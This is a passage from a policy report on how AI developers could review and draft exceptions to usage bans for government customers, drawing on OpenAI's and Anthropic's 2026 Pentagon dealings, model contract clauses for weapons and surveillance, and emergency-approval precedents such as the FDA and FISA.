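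One workable arrangement is a panel of four employees and three outsiders. The employees should understand the model, its safeguards, security and the law. The outsiders might include a former judge, a former government inspector and someone who has worked with people harmed by the kind of use under review.

When a request is secret, the customer's government could refuse clearance to an outsider it finds troublesome and leave the developer's employees to decide. The developer should recruit several cleared outsiders in advance and send back any request that none of them may read.

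The developer should publish the outsiders' names and at least the expertise of the employees. If a member faces a credible threat, the developer can withhold that member's name and have the board confirm their qualifications.

**Conflicts of interest.** NSABB (2023) asks any member whose interests a matter affects, or appears to affect, to leave the meeting. A developer should copy that rule but define "interests" carefully. Most people with clearances have worked for a defence or intelligence agency, so excluding everyone who has would leave few candidates. A narrower rule could exclude anyone who has worked for the applicant or its contractors in the past two years, or is seeking work with them.

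**Voting.** Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven members misjudges 20% of requests and that their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to approve | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 15% |
| All seven | Almost none | 79% |

Real panels will do worse than this, because members read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes. The table still shows that unanimity is a poor rule, because one mistaken member can block a good request. Five votes is a reasonable threshold for uses that could cause serious harm. It also means the panel's four employees cannot approve such a use without at least one outsider. The developer could accept four votes for uses whose harm it can easily reverse.

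The panel should give written reasons for every decision, covering the main facts, how it applied each criterion, and any dissent. The applicant should receive the full reasons, except anything that would expose security details, and the public should get a summary. The HHS group's published descriptions covered only a few projects, but they show that an oversight body can usefully describe sensitive work without revealing how to do it.

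An applicant should be able to appeal if it has new facts or thinks the panel misread the policy. Different people should hear the appeal, because the original panel would be defending its own decision.

The chief executive is the hardest person to keep out of these decisions. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's chief executive negotiated personally with a senior official, and a government that a panel turns down will naturally appeal to the chief executive too. A rule that lets the chief executive block an exception the panel approved, but not grant one it refused, would limit this pressure. The board could still abolish the rule, but it would have to do so openly if the developer had published it.

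### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft has run an internal process of this kind since 2019. Staff must report to its Office of Responsible AI any planned use of AI that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) records more than 900 submissions since the programme began, including 300 in 2023.

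The HHS group received four cases in seven years. The comparison is loose, since Microsoft's categories are far broader and cover its own products as well as customers' projects. But the numbers are some evidence that a company can get staff to refer cases when the triggers describe recognisable harms and referral is a routine duty.

Microsoft has also distinguished between uses of facial recognition that a flat ban would treat alike. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply the technology to a California police force that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers stopped. Microsoft feared that errors would lead police to question innocent women and members of minorities too often. It agreed to supply a prison, where the setting was more limited, Reuters reported.

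Microsoft's process is a weaker model for independence. An internal office runs it, and the published totals count submissions, so outsiders can learn little from them about how often the office refused or changed a project. The decision is also different, because Microsoft reviews sensitive uses that its rules may well allow, while an exceptions panel reviews uses that the developer has already prohibited. The panel should therefore expect fewer cases and require stronger reasons to approve them.

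### Whether a company should decide at all

Even a careful panel would belong to a developer whose board the public cannot vote out. Critics argue that elected officials should decide how a state uses surveillance or force, because voters can remove them and legislatures and courts can restrain them. If a minister must accept the panel's refusal, a private firm is in effect making public policy, and may do so according to its owners' values.

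A common reply is that any supplier may decline a sale, and the California court left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. This is persuasive when the government has good alternatives, but less so when only one or two models can do the job, because a refusal may then determine whether the state can act at all. The reply also does not fully cover conditional exceptions, under which the developer would supervise how an agency behaves after the sale.

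Deferring to a government because it was elected has limits too. Voters cannot punish a government for a programme kept secret from them. Some state customers answer to no voters, and even an elected government may use a model against the opposition or a minority that cannot outvote it. The argument for deferring to a government is strongest when an independent court or legislature can see what the agency is doing.

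The developer has seen how the model fails and may know, when officials do not, that good results in a demonstration will not hold up in the field. This gives it a strong claim to refuse a use because the model is unreliable. But technical knowledge gives it much less authority over whether police should be allowed to track protesters with a model that works perfectly. That is a political question, though engineers can explain how cheap such tracking has become.

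In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic therefore had a stronger case when it called Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons than when it argued that surveillance law was out of date. It may be right about the law, but that is an argument for changing it, and such changes are better debated in public than in a contract negotiation.

Legislation would address much of the criticism. A statute could list prohibited government uses, require an independent body to approve exceptions, and apply the same rules to every developer, so that an agency could not switch to a more permissive developer. The EU has done part of this for police facial recognition.

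Without such a law for biological research, successive administrations have written five policies since 2012, and each could replace the last. These policies work mainly through conditions on federal money, so they have little power over privately funded laboratories. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous research at all US organisations would need further legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute. GAO says the board proposed in that year's bills would approve funding, a stronger power than the HHS group's right to advise.

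But a legislature may take years to act, and it may then give its own agencies very broad permission. A developer also sells to governments whose legislatures are not free. The developer will have to make some of these decisions in the meantime, but it could defer to the law when a freely elected legislature has specifically authorised a use and an independent body approves each case. The panel could then limit itself to asking whether the model is reliable enough and whether the safeguards work. A general statement that the use is lawful should not be enough, because it may mean only that nobody has yet legislated on it.

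## Writing the terms of an exception

When a review panel approves a request, someone has to write down exactly what it approved. In the invented ransomware case, the police asked to break into four servers, and the reviewer let the request proceed only for the two that a judge's warrant covered. If the signed exception mentions only "operations against ransomware gangs", the police could enter all four, and another unit could rely on the same permission a year later.

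### What an exception should state

Suppose the panel approves the request for the two servers. The developer could write these terms:

| Term | Wording for the ransomware case | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and unit | The 14 named analysts of the ransomware unit; the integrator's three engineers may maintain the system but not run operations | Anyone in the police force could claim the permission |
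| Purpose | Recovering the keys that unlock the 11 hospitals' files | The police could use the same access to build an unrelated case |
| Permitted acts | Writing, testing and running code to enter the two servers and copy the keys | A purpose alone would allow any method |
| Acts still forbidden | Opening patient records, deleting files, entering any other computer | Analysts already inside a server may be tempted to look around |
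| Model version | The version that the police tested | Another version might damage files more often |
| Data | Apart from the keys and the log, the police delete everything they copied within seven days | The police would hold a second copy of the stolen records |
| Human approval | A named analyst approves each command before it runs | "Human oversight" could mean a weekly meeting |
| Onward sharing | The keys go to the hospitals; other agencies get nothing without a new exception | An agency that the panel would refuse could ask the police for the results |
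| Logging | The system records every prompt, command and approval in a log that the unit cannot edit, and the police inspectorate reads it weekly | Nobody outside the unit would learn of a breach |
| End date | 60 days after signing, or when the police have the keys, if sooner | A one-off permission could become a permanent tool |
| Breach | The unit stops, reports the breach within 72 hours and loses the permission until the inspectorate and the developer agree to restore it | The developer's only remedy would be to end the whole contract |

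The developer should add that everything the exception does not permit stays prohibited, and that the exception overrides any conflicting term in the main contract. Otherwise the police could rely on a broad licence elsewhere in the paperwork and ignore the exception's limits.

This much detail can slow the analysts down. If the gang moves the keys to a third server on day 20, the analysts need an amendment before they can enter it, and the keys may be gone by then. The developer could instead permit entry to "any server that the warrant covers", so that a judge who adds a server to the warrant also extends the exception. This wording is safe only because the judge is independent of the police.

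### OpenAI's Pentagon contract, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on 28 February 2026 and further wording on 2 March. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) reports that the two sides negotiated the deal in a few days and that OpenAI announced the additions after a backlash that included a user boycott. Its author, Jessica Tillipman, is a government procurement law scholar at George Washington University and one of the contract's closest critics.

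An exception raises much the same drafting problems as the contract, even though the contract permits use broadly, with limits, and an exception allows only a narrow use that is otherwise prohibited.

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The published wording doesn't specify a unit, task or end date, so any further limits have to come from the later clauses.

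OpenAI announced a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The contract is narrower, saying only that the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes Department policy, so if it dropped the requirement for some class of weapon, the clause might no longer cover that class.

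The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same authorities require human approval. The contract also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems. Testing can make a weapon more reliable, but a weapon that passes the tests may still fire without human approval.

The February wording on surveillance rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, such as a limit on how long the agency keeps data, so a government lawyer could argue that the clause covers none of them.

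The March additions are better. The first prohibits using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, including tracking with personal data it has bought. This closes the gap that a loosely worded surveillance ban leaves for purchased data.

The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Suppose a Pentagon analyst asks the model to map a foreign militia's contacts, and the answer includes the phone numbers and movements of 300 Americans. The analyst meant to study the militia, so the Pentagon could say nobody intentionally watched Americans. Tillipman argues that without a definition covering such foreseeable results, or a procedure for handling them, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". A simple procedure would require the analyst to report and delete the Americans' records.

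OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the services without a new agreement. This is the part of the deal closest to a case-by-case exception, because a named kind of customer must seek separate approval. However, OpenAI describes this promise separately from the contract language it quotes, so it is unclear how binding it is. The promise also doesn't cover who receives the results, so another Pentagon office could run a search and pass the answers to an intelligence agency. An exception therefore needs a term on sharing results.

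OpenAI says the contract's limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published wording gives little support for this. It specifies a dated version of only one document, the 2023 directive. It cites other laws by name and refers to "applicable law", which most readers would take to mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. The "1978" in "FISA Act of 1978" is part of the name of a surveillance law that Congress has amended many times.

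An unpublished clause may contain the freeze, but the freeze would fix only the text of the law, not how government lawyers read it. A developer that wants a reliable freeze should attach copies of the laws and policies to the contract, along with the government's current interpretation of the disputed words.

### The safety stack and the power to interpret

OpenAI's main defence is that the Pentagon could not easily break the limits even if it wanted to. OpenAI runs its own safety stack in the cloud, supplies security-cleared engineers to help the government use the system, and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not provide.

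The last point is persuasive for weapons that must work without a connection, but weaker for a drone with a reliable data link, which could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

Tillipman accepts that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a prohibited use as it happens. But if the stack blocks a lawful use, the published clauses do not settle whether OpenAI's control of its safeguards outranks the Pentagon's right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would put its own right first, since in it he tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

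Altman has also said the arrangement depends partly on goodwill. He told OpenAI staff he hoped its models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

Tillipman's broader criticism is about who interprets the terms. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI defined similar limits by pointing to laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets first and often alone. If OpenAI disagrees, it can start a dispute, but the resolution may come months or years after the use in question.

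Tillipman thinks this is also why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, since they removed the risk that a supplier would cut off the model mid-operation. OpenAI could fairly reply that courts and elected officials should interpret the law, not a company. But a court can rule only if someone brings it a case, and few people will learn how the Pentagon used a model on a classified network. A better contract would send disagreements about its meaning to someone both sides named in advance, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, and set a deadline for the answer.

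### What the contract files add

More records of the Pentagon's AI contracts became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the agreements Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, along with later amendments.

All four agreements let the Pentagon give the companies test data and brief them on missions and threats, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Pentagon can therefore tell a developer a lot about planned uses when it wants to, which weakens the argument that developers could never learn enough to review an exception.

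A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract confirms that the company will place engineers with military units, including combat commands. According to the wording The Intercept quotes, they will help government staff install and use the system. OpenAI has said publicly that cleared staff will also have a safety role. A section called "System Oversight" may include a duty to check for misuse, but the government redacted all of it. The public therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff have any power to stop a prohibited use.

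The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that the companies agreed to no oversight terms, because the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

A more heated dispute is about a phrase in one version of OpenAI's contract, labelled "P00003", that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had agreed to that wording, the Pentagon could have treated a block by the safety stack as a breach of contract.

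Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, presents evidence that OpenAI agreed to the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government marked none of the released documents as drafts. A separate document shows both sides signing a "P00003" on 6 February. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

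OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to such language. It says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft, and one of its officials suggested that there "might be some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract.

Both sides say the Pentagon asked for the phrase, and they disagree only about how OpenAI responded. The lawyer's retraction is awkward but proves little, since a lawyer handling hundreds of pages could easily confuse two versions with the same number. Releasing the signed text, even with redactions, would settle the dispute. A developer can avoid such confusion by giving every draft of an exception its own number and recording the signed draft in the exception register.

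The phrase is also poorly drafted, because "minimal" doesn't set a number that anyone can check. Some refusals are mistakes, and a customer may reasonably want a limit on them. The two sides could agree on one set of test requests that the contract permits and another that it prohibits. The contract could then require the model to refuse no more than 2% of the first set and at least 99% of the second.

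### How the type of contract changes the remedies

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Duffy argues in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that this is the only way OpenAI can enforce them. Termination would end the permitted uses along with the prohibited one, and it would come after the harm. The government may also prevent a company from withdrawing its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until the government had a replacement.

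A developer's other options depend on the type of contract. Ordinary procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, which let the government order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience. The supplier can bring claims under the Contract Disputes Act, but it normally has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, it usually gets money. Money may make up for an unpaid invoice, but it does little for people whom an agency has unlawfully watched, since they are not parties to the contract. An end date is more useful here than a right to sue, because the permission lapses without anyone having to win a case.

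The Pentagon also uses "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside that rulebook. Anthropic's July 2025 award was one of these. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not say which type it had signed. In the released files, its February terms appear as amendments to its own July 2025 prototype deal, which suggests that it probably signed an "other transaction" agreement too. A developer with a strong bargaining position can negotiate suspension rights, deadlines and an outside party to resolve disputes. One that signs in a hurry may end up with fewer protections than an ordinary Pentagon supplier has under the standard rules.

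A developer that sells through an integrator may have no contract with the agency. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. If the agency breaks a limit, the developer can complain only to the integrator, which may not want to confront its largest customer. The agency, the integrator and the developer should therefore all sign the exception. If the agency refuses, the developer can require the integrator to copy the terms into its government contract and pass on every log and breach report.

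Developers have sometimes relied on publicity instead, and public pressure helped produce OpenAI's March additions. But Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the D.C. Circuit's September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, nearly extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it did not require the supplier to retrain the model.

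Under that draft, an agency would rarely have needed an exception, because it would already have had permission for every lawful use. One paragraph allowed the agency and the supplier to revise the licence for a particular order. A developer could have used it to restore its prohibitions, but only if the agency agreed.

After industry objected, GSA published a new draft in June. The draft limited the licence to the specific purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October as a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

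*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) summarises the final clause without mentioning an "any lawful" licence or a ban on refusals, so the narrower licence probably survived. The government can still suspend a model "at any time". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the final text but said its broad wording on objectivity leaves officials some room "to force the hand of a vendor".

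GSA's final AI contract clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A civilian agency's contract may therefore override a limit that appears only in the developer's usage policy. If the licence is still tied to the scope of work, a developer writing an exception should put the limit in that scope.

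The March draft counted logs as government data and let a supplier's staff read such data only when strictly necessary. A developer that expects to audit an exception should therefore get a written right to read the logs, or name an inspector who has that right.

Some of GSA's deadlines are worth copying. Suppliers must report a material violation of the final clause within 72 hours, and a material weakening of a model's safeguards within seven days. An agency can't easily argue that 72 hours is too short when its own suppliers must meet the same deadline. The March draft also asked suppliers to run a major new model alongside the old one for 30 days before replacing it. During that overlap, the customer could repeat the tests that an exception depends on.

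### What Congress might add

Congress could write some of these limits into law, mainly through the annual defence authorisation bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put strong limits in the final text. The bill had not become law by early December, so a developer cannot yet count on it to fill gaps in a contract.

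### Redrafting the weapons clause

OpenAI's weapons clause is a good one to redraft, because it covers the use that caused much of the trouble between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In substance, it reads:

> The AI system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

An enforceable version might read:

> 1. The model may not choose a weapon's target or instruct a weapon to fire until a named officer has seen the evidence for that target and approved it.
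> 2. Paragraph 1 does not apply to defence against incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed drones if a commander has switched on the defensive mode for a stated area and no more than 12 hours.
> 3. These limits apply even where law or Department policy would permit more.
> 4. The system records every approval and every use of the defensive mode, and blocks any other firing instruction. The Department's inspector general reads the records each month.
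> 5. The Department reports any breach to the developer within 72 hours. The model's use with that weapon then stops until a referee, whom both sides named before signing, has reviewed the breach. All other uses continue.

Paragraph 1 replaces "independently direct" with two acts that an inspector can look for in a log. Under the original wording, the Pentagon could argue that a model that picks every target isn't acting independently if a soldier presses the button. The requirement to see the evidence makes the approval more than a formality, and an inspector could tell from the log if it became one. For example, an officer who approves 200 targets in a four-hour shift has spent an average of 72 seconds on each.

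Paragraph 2 settles the missile question that Michael put to Amodei in December 2025, so nobody has to call the developer during an attack. It also replaces Anthropic's phrase "and similar uses" with a list. The condition that nobody is on board stops a commander from describing an attack on a crewed aircraft as missile defence. This condition would exclude some legitimate defence, such as shooting down a crewed bomber, and an officer would still have to approve the target in those cases.

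Paragraph 3 means the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy, and it removes the need to freeze the law.

Paragraph 4 puts the check inside the government's network, where it can work even if the developer sees nothing. The Pentagon could still remove the block on a system it runs itself, but the inspector general might notice that approvals were missing.

The narrow penalty in paragraph 5 is easier to use than termination. It also addresses part of the Pentagon's complaint about a company veto, because the referee decides when the model can be used with that weapon again.

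The Pentagon would probably refuse paragraph 3, which conflicts with Hegseth's January memo. A weaker fallback would let the Pentagon change the limits after 90 days' written notice. The government would then make the final decision on the limits, but the developer would have those 90 days to decide whether to keep supplying the model.

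## Handling urgent requests

The redrafted weapons clause would let a commander switch on missile defence without asking the developer. Other emergencies will arise that no contract mentions, and the Pentagon's objection to exceptions is strongest in those cases. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Amodei replied that Anthropic's limits concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions.

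Whether a company enters the chain of command depends on how the exception works. A developer can choose from three designs:

- **Permission in real time:** the customer contacts the developer during the emergency and waits for an answer.
- **Approval in advance:** the two sides agree beforehand which emergencies justify which uses, and the customer decides when one has begun.
- **Use first, review afterwards:** the customer acts on its own authority and justifies the decision later to someone who can impose consequences.

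### Permission in real time

US medicine has a version of real-time permission that works well. A doctor with a dying patient and no satisfactory treatment can phone the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ask to use an unapproved drug. If an FDA official agrees, treatment can start at once. The doctor must notify an ethics board within five working days and send the FDA the full paperwork within 15. The manufacturer must also agree to supply the drug, and the FDA cannot force it to.

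In 2017, GAO reported that the FDA had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 urgent and non-urgent requests for unapproved drugs over four years. The FDA typically answered emergency requests within hours. A doctor usually applies only after the manufacturer has agreed to provide the drug, which filters out many weak requests, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the review was lax.

Officials can allow emergency access to a treatment and still learn little about whether it works. In 2020, a programme under the same broad rules gave tens of thousands of Covid patients blood plasma from people who had recovered. The programme had no comparison group, and later randomised trials found little or no benefit for most hospital patients. A developer should likewise treat a successful emergency use as weak evidence that its model is reliable.

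Impostors also exploit urgent requests. US law lets technology companies give police customer data without a court order if the companies believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police officers had used these emergency requests to obtain data from Apple and Meta the previous year. A developer that takes emergency calls needs a list of authorised callers and a way to verify their identity.

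Staffing the phone around the clock is expensive. A year has 8,760 hours, so at 1,500 working hours per person, the developer needs almost six people to keep one reviewer on duty at all times. That is more than the 3.3 reviewers in the earlier estimate for ordinary requests. It would cost less to have reviewers take calls at home, but they can't do that if the details are secret.

A phone line for granting permission is too slow for missile defence, even when fully staffed, and an enemy may jam it. Requiring a call would probably also conflict with US policy, because an unanswered call could stop the mission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system their personnel depend on. Real-time permission is better suited to civilian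 requests that can wait an hour or two, such as a police search for an abducted child.

### Approval in advance

The Pentagon already uses advance approval in its rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, generally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Some defensive systems can skip this review, but they must fire only at equipment and have an operator who can stop them. One such category protects bases and crewed vehicles or ships from attacks that are very fast or overwhelming in number.

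The directive contains an exception for fast-moving combat that commanders can rely on without calling anyone. A Pentagon official's objection that nobody can lead tactical operations "by exception" is therefore much weaker against permissions that the two sides settle beforehand.

The directive also allows for urgent needs outside those categories. Any of four senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the military must still test the weapon under realistic conditions. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to do the skipped review later.

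Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

There is little public information about the review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That could be because no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or because officials had waived it. The statement is also now seven years old.

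The directive may also change soon. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in September. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still relied on the 2023 text as of 23 September. The duty to notify Congress also applies to any successor directive, but a new version could let officials waive testing too. A developer that relies on the testing requirement should write it into the exception instead of citing the directive.

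### Use first, review afterwards

Emergency surveillance orders show how a government can act before a court approves and still be subject to the court's review. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires a court order before the US government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist inside the country. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap immediately but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days.

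The attorney general must also believe that the facts would justify an ordinary order. In an emergency, the government can apply later, but the standard of proof is the same. If the court refuses the application, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot disclose what it collected or use it as evidence. However, it may use some information that indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

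The use of emergency approvals can grow quickly. Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in the previous year, over three times the total for the 23 years before the September 11 attacks. The government was investigating many more suspected terrorists, so the increase isn't evidence of abuse. Congress has also extended the deadline for seeking court approval after an emergency order, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The EU's AI Act gives police only 24 hours to request authorisation for urgent facial recognition.

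The FBI's "exigent letters" show how emergency requests can be abused when no court reviews them afterward. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 letters asking for customers' records, outside the emergency wiretap procedure. In many of them, the FBI claimed that the matter was urgent and that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general found that some requests involved no emergency and that the FBI had often not asked for the promised subpoena. This happened even though some phone company employees worked inside FBI offices. A developer should therefore not assume that engineers it places with a government customer will expose false emergencies.

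After-the-fact review also needs someone with time to do it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. An exception should therefore specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. For most uses, the permission should lapse, so that the customer has a reason to get the review done.

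This design suits uses whose harm can be at least partly reversed. If police search location data without good reason, a reviewer can order them to delete the results. Later review can't undo a missile strike on an airliner. It can discourage abuse of lethal force, but the main protection has to come from limits that both sides agree on in advance.

### The Pentagon's exemptions from its own ban

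After designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon needed its own process for urgent exceptions. A 6 March memo from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, first reported by CBS News, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

The memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). They covered only mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". The unit had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

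These conditions are close to what a developer might ask of a state customer: a specific need, evidence that permitted tools can't meet it, and safeguards. The Pentagon evidently thought its own units could meet these conditions without endangering operations. It would still object to a company making the decision, but its memo weakens any claim that case-by-case review can't work in national security.

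The Pentagon's use of these exemptions is poorly documented. Puresource News, a little-known website, reports that the administration authorised a waiver for the National Security Agency to use Anthropic's Mythos model. The claim is unconfirmed, and the site does not make clear whether the waiver came through Davies's process.

The Pentagon also extended the deadline for everyone, twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first memo moved the deadline to 2 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), a nearly identical memo dated 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The new memo also dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A later deadline lets every unit continue without writing a risk plan. A developer should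 therefore require a new decision to extend an emergency permission, because otherwise the customer may prolong it just by moving the date.

The "no viable alternative" test became harder to meet as the Pentagon brought in other models. By 10 September, Emil Michael was telling reporters that the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users of Maven, Palantir's military system, had moved months earlier and preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, but a unit that had no alternative in March might well have had one by September. Any renewal should therefore require a new assessment of the need.

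NSPM-11 sets firmer limits on related exceptions. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may allow necessary work to continue for up to a year. They must require safeguards and extra oversight, and personally report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A developer could copy the one-year maximum and the rule that a senior official must sign the report.

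### A model emergency clause for missile defence

The defensive mode in the redrafted weapons clause needs more detail before a commander can rely on it. A fuller version might read:

The defensive mode is available when sensors show missiles, shells or uncrewed drones approaching a defended area, or when the commander has a specific warning of such an attack within 12 hours. The model may track these objects, rank them by danger, assign interceptors and order them to fire, but it may not select people, crewed aircraft or anything on the ground. An operator must be able to stop it at any time. The commander responsible for defending the area may activate the mode, as may the duty officer if the commander is unavailable, and neither needs to contact the developer. The system records each activation automatically, and within 72 hours the Department tells the developer the duration, the model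 version and any malfunction, though it may withhold the location and the operation. The mode ends when the threat has passed or after 12 hours, whichever comes first, and a senior officer outside the unit must approve each further period, with a new reason. Within 14 days, the inspector general decides whether the conditions for activation were met and sends the finding to the developer and the referee named in the contract. If there was no emergency, an honest mistake leads to retraining or a correction to the sensors. If the commander knowingly invented or exaggerated the threat, only a senior officer outside the unit may activate the mode there until the referee restores the commander's authority.

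Suppose radar at an airbase detects 40 drones at 2:10 a.m. The commander switches on the mode at 2:11 without waiting for the developer's permission. The last drone falls at 2:48, and the mode ends. The developer learns of the activation within 72 hours of its start and knows which model version to examine if an interceptor missed.

At a second base, a commander activates the mode because of "regional tension" and leaves it on for 12 hours, during which it shoots down a farmer's survey drone. The inspector general finds that the trigger was not met, because general tension is not a specific warning. The remedy depends on whether the commander misunderstood the rule or knowingly used it to avoid approving targets one by one.

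The review should judge the commander's decision by what the commander knew at the time. If a radar fault showed an incoming missile, punishing the commander for acting on it would teach others to hesitate. The remedy for a breach also has to leave the base defended. Under the general weapons clause, a breach suspends the model's use with that weapon, but suspending it in missile defence could expose troops who did nothing wrong. Moving the decision to another officer avoids this.

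The clause fits NSPM-11 better than a phone call would, because the time limit and the controls are in the government's system and the developer cannot switch anything off. The government could still remove those controls. A bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would help by requiring autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses.

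### Requests that no emergency clause can rescue

An emergency can justify a faster decision but doesn't make an untested model reliable. Even the waiver in Directive 3000.09 leaves the testing rules in place. The directive also requires a new review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A developer can use the same list of changes to decide whether earlier tests cover an urgent request.

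In these invented cases, the tests covered one model version defending a desert base against small drones.

| Urgent request | Does the clause cover it? | What the customer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Defend a similar desert base against the same drones | Yes | No alternative needed |
| Use a version released last week | No, because an update can change how the model behaves | Keep using the tested version |
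| Defend a ship, where waves confuse the radar | No | Let the model advise while officers approve each shot |
| Intercept a hypersonic missile | No, because the tests included nothing that fast | Use an interceptor system built and tested for it |
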